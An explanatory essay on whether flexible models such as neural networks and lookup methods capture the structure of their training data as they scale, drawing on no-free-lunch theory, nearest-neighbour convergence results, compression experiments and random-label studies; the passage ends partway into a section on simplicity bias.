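# Do flexible statistical models capture the structure of their training data as they scale?

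## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how data arise. It has adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a learning method sets by fitting the model to examples. Some models are rigid. A straight line, for example, has two parameters and can fit only data that lie roughly along a line. A model is flexible if its parameters can be set to fit almost any dataset of the relevant kind closely. High-degree polynomials are flexible in this sense, as are large neural networks, the many-layered models behind today's chatbots and image generators. A common view in machine learning is that a flexible enough model, able to retain much of a large enough dataset, will come to capture the structure of that data as the model and dataset grow.

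The claim can be read in a weak or a strong form. The weak form is that a flexible method's predictions approach the best possible as the amount of data grows without limit. This has been proved for some methods. The strong form is that, at scales people can actually reach, a large enough model will also represent the process that produced the data, such as the rules of a game when it is trained on game records. This is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between learners and datasets.

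### Points from a noisy curve

Suppose someone throws a ball straight up at 20 metres per second, and a sensor records its height at twenty evenly spaced moments before it lands, about four seconds later. The true height after t seconds is 20t − 4.9t² metres. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of half a metre, or a variance of 0.25 square metres. The throw, gravity and the sensor together make up the generating process. Its structure is the part that can be used to predict new readings, which here is the parabola. The twenty particular errors arose by chance in this sample.

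Generalisation is good performance on examples that the learning method did not use. Test loss measures it as the average error on new data. Here, the error is the squared difference between the predicted height and a new reading. Even someone who knew the parabola exactly would have a test loss of 0.25, because nobody can predict the sensor's error on a new reading. This minimum is called the irreducible loss. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their test loss is the average negative log probability they assigned to the token that came next.

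Many curves can fit the twenty readings. The best-fitting parabola passes near them and has a test loss of about 0.29. Straight lines joining the readings pass through every one and have a test loss of about 0.42. A polynomial of degree 19 also passes through every reading, but between the first two readings it typically misses the true height by hundreds of metres.

Error on the training data is zero for both the joined dots and the degree-19 polynomial, so it can't distinguish between them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains why in a notebook, *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024). Training error understates a method's error on new readings to the extent that each prediction moves with the random error in its own reading. Under an exact fit, the prediction moves one for one with that error. If the sensor then takes a second reading at the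 same moment, the prediction contains the old error and the reading contains a new one, so the expected squared difference is twice the noise variance, or 0.5. This figure is the same for every exact fit, so good and bad ones differ only in their predictions at moments without a reading.

A method's inductive bias is the set of preferences by which it picks one of the many functions that fit the data. The forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives a larger example. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should generalise very poorly, while a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, generalises well. According to the post, this is puzzling only because the data are few relative to what the network can express; with unlimited data, classical theory already explains generalisation for any reasonably well-behaved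 learner.

Capacity is how much a model can fit or store. Researchers often measure it in parameters, though the count can mislead. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) mentions the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α. A standard measure of the capacity of a family of functions is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. By this measure, the capacity of the sine curves is infinite, because a fast enough wave can fit any labelling of any number of suitably placed points. High capacity also tells us little about learning. The forum post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out that theorems that neural networks can approximate any reasonable function have counterparts for polynomials and even lookup tables, and that these theorems don't establish how large the model must be.

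Retention means keeping information about particular training examples, whether as stored copies or in the parameters. The degree-19 polynomial retains all twenty readings, because evaluating it at the times of the readings gives them back. Memorisation is the narrower case of retaining details that knowledge of the generating process would not supply. A model that returns 20.4 metres for the top of the throw may have memorised nothing, because the parabola gives the same answer, but one that returns the sensor's reading of 21.1 metres has memorised a measurement error.

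### Two senses of "interpolation"

In research on neural networks, interpolation usually means fitting every training example exactly, including the noise. In everyday use, it means estimating a value between known points, such as the ball's height halfway between two readings. A method can do either without the other. For example, the fitted parabola estimates heights between the readings but passes through almost none of them.

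The everyday sense is also hard to apply when there are many inputs. With one input, such as time, the meaning of "between" is clear. With several, the natural extension is the convex hull, the region inside a tight wrapping around the training points. Every point in it is a weighted average of training points. When the inputs have hundreds of independent coordinates, nearly all data points lie at about the same distance from the centre, and any two of them lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The midpoint of two such points is only about 0.7 times as far from the centre as the points are, and averages of more points are closer still. So new data almost never land in the region these averages fill. Balestriero and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, conclude that practically every prediction on such data is for a point outside the hull.

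This result does not imply that the models range far beyond their data. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) discusses it alongside a proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet proposes that natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel grids, so "between" could mean between two images along that surface. Freeborn thinks both descriptions are probably right. However, the model still has to find the surface, which is a large part of what it must learn.

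### Three tests of capture

A model may capture structure by predicting from it, representing it, or using it on new tasks. A model passes the prediction test if it has low test loss on new data of the same kind. It passes the representation test if something inside it corresponds to the states and rules of the process that generated the data; researchers call such a representation a world model. It passes the use test if it can do something with that process that its training did not cover.

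A table built from a million readings of identical throws could hold the average reading for each hundredth of a second. Its test loss would be within one per cent of the irreducible 0.25, so it would pass the prediction test about as well as anything could. But it would consist of about four hundred separate numbers, and nothing in it would correspond to launch speed or gravity.

The fitted parabola does better on representation. Its coefficients are near 20 and −4.9, which are the launch speed and minus half the acceleration due to gravity. If someone then throws the ball at 30 metres per second, it is at 40.4 metres after two seconds, but the fitted parabola still gives 20.4 because its only input is time. A physicist could correct this by changing the coefficient for launch speed. But a learner that has seen only identical throws can't tell which coefficient depends on the thrower and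 which on the planet, so it can't predict the new throw even though its coefficients are right for the old ones.

Shalizi's notebook on language models, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), gives an example with an exact answer. In his "even process", a machine with two states emits zeros and ones. In state A, a coin toss determines whether it emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to state B. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. Ones therefore come in blocks of even length, and the best possible prediction needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the number of ones since the last zero is odd or even.

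A model that predicts from just the last k symbols lacks that bit only when all k are ones. For even k, this happens with probability 2^(−k/2), or about once in a thousand for a window of twenty. Widening the window keeps lowering the test loss, but the model improves by adding longer and longer contexts, each as a special case, and never learns the two-state machine.

Language models also have a maximum context length, so Shalizi argues that they share this limitation in principle, though he says he has no idea what it implies in practice. The limitation applies only to runs of ones longer than the context window. Within the window, a network could apply a general rule for odd and even runs or store a long list of cases, and a low test loss is compatible with both.

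*Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger et al., 2024) similarly argues that two language models can assign almost identical probabilities to text, and so have equivalent test loss, but still differ markedly in how they extend a rule to unfamiliar inputs or respond to further training. Test loss weights each input by how often it occurs, so it can barely register even large differences between the models on inputs that almost never appear in the data.

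A formal result also favours the strong form. Shalizi, who proved it with James Crutchfield in 2001, cites it in the same notebook. If a predictor gets the probabilities of the next symbol exactly right, and updates its internal state using only the old state and the newest symbol, then it also gets the probabilities right any number of symbols ahead. The smallest such predictor also reveals a good deal about the structure of the process generating the symbols. So prediction can lead to representation if the predictor is exact, updates in this way and is as small as possible. Shalizi considers it an open and important question whether anything like this happens in current language models.

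### What flexibility and data cannot settle

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, shows how much learning depends on inductive bias. For example, if three inputs, A, B and C, each have an output of 0 or 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A learner is given the outputs at A and B and has to predict the output at C. One learner predicts the same output as at B, and another predicts the opposite.

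| Output at A | Output at B | True output at C | Copying learner | Contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner predicts the output at C correctly for four of the eight functions, and no rule can do better. The functions come in pairs that agree at A and B and differ at C. A rule that uses only the outputs at A and B must make the same prediction for both functions in a pair, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. Flexibility does not help, because two functions still fit the data even when the model can express all eight. More data do not help either until they include C. With twenty inputs and the outputs known for nineteen, two of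 about a million possible functions still fit, and they differ at the twentieth input.

In general, for n inputs and k possible outputs, k^(n−m) functions fit m observations, and at any unseen input exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*).

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts the objection that real problems are not a uniform draw from all possible functions, and says the uniform average is a tool for proving things rather than a belief about the world. But he denies that non-uniformity alone favours any particular learner, because the world might be non-uniform in a way that suits its rival. A learner's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. For example, the copying learner is right nine times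 in ten if neighbouring inputs share an output nine times in ten, while the contrary learner is equally accurate if they share one only once in ten.

Wolpert applies the argument to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing whichever method predicts them best. Choosing the method that predicts them worst does equally well when averaged over all possible targets. He argues that scientists' preference for cross-validation therefore rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

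Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner cannot acquire all of its inductive bias from experience. The same counting applies if each past problem is treated as a single observation, because the next problem can still be anything. In their toy model of evolution, if the first creatures are a uniform sample of all possible functions, those that survive three days of selection do no better than chance on the fourth.

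It is harder to say which bias to use. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11. The rule "return the input" fits these points and predicts 0 at input 0. A cubic, in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, fits equally well and predicts 9. Most people prefer the straight line as simpler, but we cannot choose between the two functions by family size, because each belongs to some family of 361 functions. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring short computer programs, with length measured relative to the information the learner already has.

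Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of simplicity as an explanation here. Classical theory connects the simplicity of a whole family of functions with a small gap between training error and test error. They know of no theorem that does this for the simplicity of an individual function, which also depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, explaining neural networks by a preference for simple functions therefore involves a substantive assumption that the word "simple" makes easy to miss. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue more generally that no purely data-driven method succeeds in all circumstances, and that a method's inductive bias determines where it succeeds.

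None of this contradicts the weak form of the claim. The table of average heights works because a ball moves very little in a hundredth of a second, and the learner has a bias that matches this fact, since it averages neighbouring readings. If heights at different instants were unrelated, even a million readings would not help predict the height at an instant the sensor had missed. Proofs of the weak form all contain some assumption of this kind. The strong form also requires the learner to favour, among the many functions that predict well, one that matches the process that generated the data.

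### Who holds which form

The writer Gwern Branwen is the best-known defender of the strong form. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* responded to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that training ever larger networks with an architecture that scales will make ever more sophisticated behaviour emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

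The argument is based on the errors that remain as a model of English improves. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces this to about 5 bits, learning vocabulary and spelling reduces it to between 3 and 4, and learning associations between words reduces it to below 3. By then the model has learned nearly all the crude regularities. Getting "he" and "she" right reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who is alive in a story reduces it by far less than that. People have an error of about 0.7 bits, and Branwen holds that the rest of the gap comes from things like causality and common sense, so "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

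Branwen argues that a network cannot avoid this by memorising. It can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. With enough data, the general method takes less space than storing the sums would.

This argument is persuasive about ideal prediction, but the strong form is about attainable prediction. Branwen lists reasons that attainable prediction might fall short of the ideal: there might not be enough text, the models might be far too small, or they might keep absorbing surface facts without learning anything deeper. Branwen thinks GPT-3 largely answered these doubts. Its results directly showed improving prediction and new abilities, which bear on the prediction and use tests, but they did not show what the network represented.

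In *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker (2023) draws on experience training many generative models at OpenAI. Betker reports that networks with very different designs produced the same images when trained on the same data for long enough, and concludes that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", with architecture affecting only efficiency. The post includes no measurements. Taken literally, the conclusion conflicts with no-free-lunch, since data alone cannot determine what a model does in unseen cases. A more defensible reading is that commonly used designs have similar biases, or that the datasets are dense enough for the remaining differences to matter little. Under either reading, models could agree with each other without matching the process that generated the data.

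Shalizi accepts the weak form but doubts that the strong form follows from it. Some compression methods, including the Lempel–Ziv method used in gzip, provably reach the best possible average prediction for any source whose statistics stay constant over time and show up in full in a single long sample. They do this by building a dictionary of repeated sequences. Shalizi would like someone to build such a dictionary from the same text as a large language model, give it as much memory, and put it inside a chatbot. If web-scale text is enough for the method to approach its limit, he expects its test loss to be comparable to the language model's. He is more curious about how the two would compare in other respects. If the dictionary predicted as well as the language model but behaved much worse, test loss could not explain the abilities of language models.

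In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that test loss falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as computation grows. The second is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls. The first can be refuted, but they argue that the second cannot be unless its defenders say in advance which abilities will appear and when. They trace the link between the two hypotheses to a belief they attribute to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who has said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it.

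Freeborn takes a middle position, arguing that neural networks often contain models of real regularities, but that these models are fragmentary and correspond poorly to the variables a scientist would choose. Freeborn calls this "fractured understanding".

It is fair to call a promise of unspecified abilities unfalsifiable, but the criticism is much weaker when the experimenter knows beforehand what process generated a model's training data. Shalizi recommends experiments of this kind. The experimenter can check whether the model treats two histories as equivalent when they lead to the same true state, and distinguishes them when they lead to different states.

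## Predictors that store all their training data

The simplest way to retain a dataset is to store a copy of it. A predictor that does this does almost nothing else during training. When a new input arrives, it looks up similar stored examples and uses them to make a prediction. Because it keeps all the data, the only remaining question is how well the stored examples predict new ones, and statisticians have proved a good deal about this.

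### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule labels a new example by finding the most similar stored example and copying its label. To diagnose a patient, for instance, it finds the past patient with the closest measurements and repeats that patient's diagnosis. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea to the *Book of Optics*, which the scholar Alhazen wrote in the early 11th century.

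The nearest-neighbour rule fits its training data exactly, including every mistaken diagnosis in the records, because each stored example is its own nearest neighbour. Even so, it predicts fairly well when data are plentiful. Cover and Hart (1967) proved in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* that, with two classes, its error rate approaches a limit of at most 2R(1 − R) as the data grow, where R is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which knows the true probability of each label for every input. R is usually above zero because two patients with identical measurements can have different conditions.

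The proof supposes that patients with measurements x are ill with probability p(x). The best classifier always picks the likelier label, so it errs with probability r(x), the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x). As records accumulate, the nearest stored patient's measurements approach x, and if p is continuous, that patient's probability of illness approaches p(x). The two patients' labels are then like two independent tosses of the same biased coin, and the copied label is wrong when the tosses differ, which happens with probability 2r(x)(1 − r(x)). Averaged over all patients, this probability is twice the mean of r minus twice the mean of r². The mean of r is R, and the mean of r² is at least R², so the limiting error rate is at most 2R(1 − R).

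If every patient has r = 0.1, then R = 0.1 and the limit is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Half of these errors occur because the new patient is unusual, and half because the stored patient is. But R is also 0.1 if the outcome is a coin toss for a fifth of patients and certain for the rest. The rule then errs on half of that fifth, so the limit is 0.1, the lowest possible error. For a given R, copying one neighbour therefore adds the most error when a little noise is spread over all the inputs.

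Cover and Hart assumed some continuity to prove their bound, but Devroye (1981) gave two short proofs in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* that it holds for every distribution of inputs and labels. In his notebook *Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* (2024), Shalizi concludes that a method can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise, and that he and others should have been less surprised when neural networks did both.

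Taking the majority label among several neighbours reduces the error caused by noise. When r is 0.1 everywhere, the limiting error falls from 18 per cent with one neighbour to 12.2 per cent with three and 10.7 per cent with five. *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1977) showed that the error approaches the best possible for every distribution if the number of neighbours, k, grows without limit while k/n, their share of the n stored examples, shrinks to zero. With a million examples, k might be a thousand. Increasing k averages out the noise, while shrinking k/n ensures that the neighbours remain close. The same result holds for numerical predictions if the outcomes have finite variance.

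Stone's theorem proves the weak form of the claim about flexible models. It implicitly assumes a version of the idea that similar inputs have similar labels, because any function it covers is close, on average, to some continuous function. Neighbours therefore become informative at a small enough scale. The theorem does not specify that scale or how much data is needed to reach it.

### How much data convergence takes

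To get a rate, we have to assume something about the function, commonly that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Suppose that a predictor averages the k nearest of n examples, each described by d numbers. Noise in the k outcomes contributes a squared error proportional to 1/k. The rest of the error comes from the distance to those examples. A region that holds a fraction k/n of the data has a volume of roughly k/n, and so a width of roughly (k/n)^(1/d). Using examples that far away contributes a squared error proportional to (k/n)^(2/d).

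A larger k reduces the first error and increases the second. The best compromise is to make k proportional to n^(2/(d+2)), and both errors then fall in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)). These errors are added to the irreducible loss.

| Numbers describing each input (d) | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 1 million times |
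| 20 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |
| 100 | about 2 million billion times | 10^51 times |

The curse of dimensionality arises because, when there are many inputs, even the nearest training examples are usually far away. If data are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square with a tenth of its width contains one per cent of them. With twenty inputs, a cube containing one per cent of the data must span 79 per cent of the range of every input, so the "neighbours" in it can differ from a new example in almost any way.

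No method can achieve a better exponent across all functions that satisfy the assumption, so the exponent is not a result of storing the data. A learner that does better must use some further regularity. For example, only a few of the inputs may matter, or the data may lie near a surface of much lower dimension, in which case that lower dimension would set the exponent.

A nearest-neighbour method uses such knowledge in its measure of distance. In the thrown-ball example, each height reading might come with its time and nineteen irrelevant numbers, such as the humidity and the sensor's serial number. If all twenty count equally, the nearest stored reading will usually be from the wrong moment. Counting only time reduces the problem to one dimension and makes it easy. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of distance can make prediction impossible, and note that practitioners can use a neural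 network to learn a good one. Much of the structure is then in the learned distance, and the rest is in the stored examples.

### Dictionaries of text

For text, the input is everything written so far, and the natural neighbours are earlier passages that ended in the same way. Lempel–Ziv coding, a family of compression methods from the late 1970s, exploits such repetition. One version, LZ78, reads a text from left to right, repeatedly cutting off the shortest piece not yet in its dictionary and adding it. Every new piece is an old entry plus one more symbol, so the program can record it as the old entry's number and that symbol. It cuts "abababababababab" into a, b, ab, aba, ba, bab and abab. The pieces get longer as the dictionary fills up, so each symbol takes less space.

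Any compressor of this kind is also a predictor. A good code gives short descriptions to likely texts, so a description of L bits implies a probability of 2^(−L). If adding a certain letter to a text would lengthen its description by three bits, the implied probability of that letter is 1/8. A dictionary that contains no grammar can therefore assign probabilities to the next letter, and the universality of Lempel–Ziv coding is also a result about prediction.

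Like Stone's theorem, this guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite data. LZ78 spells out one symbol in full for every dictionary entry, and the average length of an entry grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Halving this overhead per symbol therefore requires squaring the length of the text, for example from a million characters to a trillion.

Shalizi proposes giving a Lempel-Ziv dictionary the same memory and training text as a language model, which would show how close web-scale text comes to the limit. In his notebook on language models, he calls this "large Lempel-Ziv" and says he would like to see the same done with other old methods. Apparently nobody has tried it. In a 2025 blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he writes that he is quite prepared for such schemes to do worse than language models, but expects the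 way they fail to be instructive.

The closest experiment he knows of is by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They used language models as compressors, with a standard technique that spends about −log₂ p bits on a symbol to which the model gave probability p. The size of the compressed file then measures the model's loss on the text. These are their results for a gigabyte of Wikipedia, as percentages of the original size:

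| Compressor | Compressed text | Compressed text plus model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, a stronger relative of gzip | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The comparison between gzip and Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, is uneven. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage may come from having retained the articles in the test, whereas gzip starts each file with an empty dictionary and can refer back only 32 kilobytes. This is why Shalizi does not count the study as his experiment.

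The small network is a fairer comparison. Delétang and colleagues trained it on only the first tenth of the file, while LZMA2 could refer back to practically anything earlier in the file. The network still compressed the text better, even when they counted its parameters as part of the compressed size. So at this scale, a network of a few megabytes captures regularities in text that a dictionary of repeated strings misses. But the network's advantage did not extend beyond text. It more than doubled the size of a file of photograph patches, which gzip reduced to 71 per cent of its original size. The dictionary method builds in fewer assumptions about its data, so its performance varies less between text and other kinds of data.

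Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it compressed images to 48 per cent of their original size and speech to 21 per cent, according to the paper's table of results (the abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4). The specialised formats PNG and FLAC compressed the images to 58.5 per cent and the speech to 30.3 per cent, respectively. Chinchilla's advantage over FLAC seems to depend heavily on the recordings. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), FLAC compressed nearly every kind of audio better than text-trained language models did. It compressed one set of 8-bit bird recordings about sixfold, compared with about fourfold for the language models.

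### A searchable copy of the training text

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) came closer to giving a lookup method the data that a language model trains on. Traditional n-gram models count how often each word follows each short sequence of words. They usually stop at sequences of five, because the table of counts grows almost exponentially with length. Infini-gram instead stores the text itself and a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so a computer can find and count them in milliseconds. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens this way, using seven bytes per token.

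The method predicts the next token by finding the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the stored text and counting which tokens followed it there. This is a nearest-neighbour rule that measures similarity by the length of the matching ending. In a test with 360 billion stored tokens, the method gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a five-token model. Before the test, Liu and colleagues removed stored documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, since the method could otherwise have copied the answers.

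The method was right more than 75 per cent of the time when at least 15 tokens matched, but such matches are uncommon. The median match was only six tokens long, even with hundreds of billions of tokens to search. This is another instance of the curse of dimensionality, because long contexts rarely recur and even the nearest stored passage is often not very similar. The method was good at finishing words, stock phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at factual recall, such as producing the first token of a name, where the relevant information may be much further back in the text or in different words.

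Liu and colleagues also averaged the stored-text predictor's probabilities with those of neural language models. They measured the result by perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict as the text. Adding 1.8 trillion stored tokens lowered the perplexity of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4.65 to 3.95, or by about 0.24 bits per token. Stored text helped even when the network had trained on the same text. In that case, it closed 25 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction for a network with 125 million parameters and 12 per cent for one with 6.7 billion. This difference would be expected if networks can store only a limited number of bits per parameter, because smaller networks would then leave out more of their training data.

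The combined model predicted text better but did not write better. In preliminary experiments, it sometimes produced an irrelevant token and then went off topic. One likely reason is that a single chance match can make the lookup method put all its probability on a bad continuation. Such errors may be rare in the human-written contexts over which the loss is averaged, but a model generating text has to continue from its own mistakes. This is some evidence for Shalizi's suspicion that two predictors with similar loss could behave very differently in a chatbot.

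Indexes have grown since then. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes a more compact index that covers 83 terabytes of text. Searches of it showed that many important tests of language models are heavily contaminated, meaning that their questions appear in the kind of web text used for training, so a model can pass them just by retaining that text.

### What a table of contexts misses

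The penalty for predicting by lookup can be calculated exactly for Shalizi's even process, in which ones come in blocks of even length. The machine that generates it spends two thirds of its time in state A, where the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one third in state B, where the next symbol is always 1. The irreducible loss is therefore two thirds of a bit per symbol. A predictor can achieve exactly this loss by remembering one bit, which records whether the current run of ones has odd or even length.

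A table of the last k symbols lacks that bit only when all k symbols are ones. Its loss is then about a quarter of a bit higher, which adds little to its average loss when k is large.

| Symbols of context | Contexts that can occur | Loss above the minimum, in bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 232 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 28,656 | 0.00025 |

The largest table is almost perfect on the prediction test, but it has to learn each context separately. A zero followed by nineteen ones appears about once in 3,000 symbols, and the table has no entry for it until it does. A smaller table could list only the number of ones since the last zero, which takes 21 entries for a context of twenty, but it would still have to learn each length separately. The one-bit predictor treats nineteen ones like any other odd run, so it doesn't need to learn that length separately.

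A predictor that stores all its data can have the same error rate as one that stores a single bit. Suppose the first predictor copies whatever followed the longest match in a very long record of the process. It is always right in state B and wrong half the time in state A, so its overall error rate is one third. The one-bit predictor can do no better, because the outcome in state A is a coin toss.

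Shalizi extends the argument to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they also have a maximum context length. But a transformer applies the same parameters to every context, while a table has a separate entry for each one.

Shalizi explains the relevant component, attention, as a form of kernel smoothing. Kernel smoothing, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed in 1964, is a softer version of the nearest-neighbour rule. It averages all the stored outcomes, weighting each by the similarity of its input to the new one. The function that measures similarity is called the kernel. If three stored outcomes are 10, 12 and 20, and their similarities are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the prediction is (10 + 6 + 2)/1.6, or 11.25.

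In a transformer, a vector (a list of numbers) represents each token in the context. To update the vector at one position, attention computes a weighted average over the tokens up to that position. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(u · Wv), where u is the vector at the current position, v is the vector of the token being weighted, and W is a matrix of parameters set by training. Transformers do this with several matrices in parallel and pass the results through a small conventional network. The examples being averaged are the tokens of the current prompt, and the training text affects the result only through the parameters. In effect, training chooses the measure of similarity, which someone has to supply for a nearest-neighbour method.

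A few such parameters are enough to handle the even process. Each vector can record the symbol, its position, and whether that position is odd or even. Attention can give nearly all its weight to the most recent zero by using a similarity that is very low for ones and rises steeply with position for zeros. The small network then compares the position of that zero with the current position. If one is odd and the other even, the run of ones has odd length and the next symbol must be 1. Otherwise, 0 and 1 are equally likely. For example, if the last zero is at position 7 and the current symbol is at position 12, there have been five ones since that zero, so the next symbol must be 1.

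The same parameters work for every run that fits in the context, so a transformer with a maximum context length does not have to handle each run as a special case. This transformer fails only when the context contains no zero, which has probability 2^(−500) for a context of 1,000 symbols.

Training may not find the compact solution, even though one exists. Long runs are so rare that getting them wrong hardly affects the loss, so a network could instead learn the common lengths one by one. Shalizi's notebook offers no experiment to distinguish these possibilities, but one is easy to design. One could train a transformer on sequences from the even process that contain no run longer than ten ones, and then show it a run of eleven. A network that tracks odd and even will predict another 1 with near certainty, whereas a network that has learned a list of lengths will have no entry for eleven.

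## Image classifiers large enough to fit random labels

The nearest-neighbour rule can fit any labels because it stores them. A neural network can store them only in its parameters, so training might fail when the labels follow no pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training image classifiers on random labels.

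### The random-label experiment

They used two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. For each network design, they trained one copy on the true labels and another on random ones, with the same settings. Random labels have nothing to do with the images, so learning them can't help with new images. These are the error rates, in per cent, without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

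| Network and dataset | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 89.5 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.5 | 40.2 | 4.8 | 99.9 |

Guessing would give test errors of 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 99.9 per cent on ImageNet, so the networks learned nothing general from the random labels. They still fitted nearly all of the labels, and training took only slightly longer than usual.

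Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only some of the labels randomised. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90 per cent only when all were random. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication of the work, concludes that networks can pick up the remaining signal while fitting the noise by brute force.

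A network doesn't have to be very large to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can give any outputs for n different inputs of d numbers each. The first d parameters turn each image into a different number, which places the images in order along a line. The network then has one "hinge" just before each image, which contributes nothing up to that point and rises or falls in a straight line after it. Each hinge affects only the images to its right, so the slopes can be set from left to right, correcting one image at a time without disturbing the earlier ones. The positions and slopes of the hinges account for the other 2n parameters. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, about 102,000 parameters are enough, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

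### Why capacity gives no useful guarantee

Under many classical guarantees, test error is very probably no higher than training error plus an allowance that depends on the capacity of the family of functions and the number of examples, but not on the labels. With random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of zero and a test error of 90 per cent, so a valid allowance must be about 90 percentage points. The allowance is just as large for the true labels, so the guarantee is correct but limits test error only to about the level of guessing, while the actual test error is 14 per cent.

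Rademacher complexity, a common measure of capacity, is the average degree to which the best function in a family can match random labels. This is almost exactly what the experiment tests, and for these networks the measure is close to its maximum. The implication, according to Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, is that we could deduce "nothing at all" about a network's test performance from its training performance.

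This does not contradict learning theory. An upper bound of 90 per cent on the error is compatible with an actual error of 14 per cent, and such bounds tighten as the number of examples grows relative to the model's capacity. A theory can also take into account the labels or the kinds of solution the training method tends to find. Cover and Hart's bound for the nearest-neighbour rule, for example, depends on the probabilities of the true labels and not on capacity.

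Capacity does not determine whether a network captures structure, in the sense of predicting from it, or stores noise. The same network did both, depending on whether the labels had structure. Nor does capacity determine how much structure a network captures. The perceptron has slightly more parameters than the small Inception network and fits the true labels equally well, but its test error is more than three times as high. One difference is that Inception applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can use a pattern learned in one corner everywhere else, while the perceptron has separate parameters for every pixel. This is evidence against Betker's view that only the dataset matters, at least at this scale.

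### Do networks favour simple functions?

Many bad functions fit the training data, so something must make training settle on a good one. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis proposed that this is a bias towards simplicity. If a network's parameters are picked at random, the network is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, including Valle-Pérez and Louis, measured and varied this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

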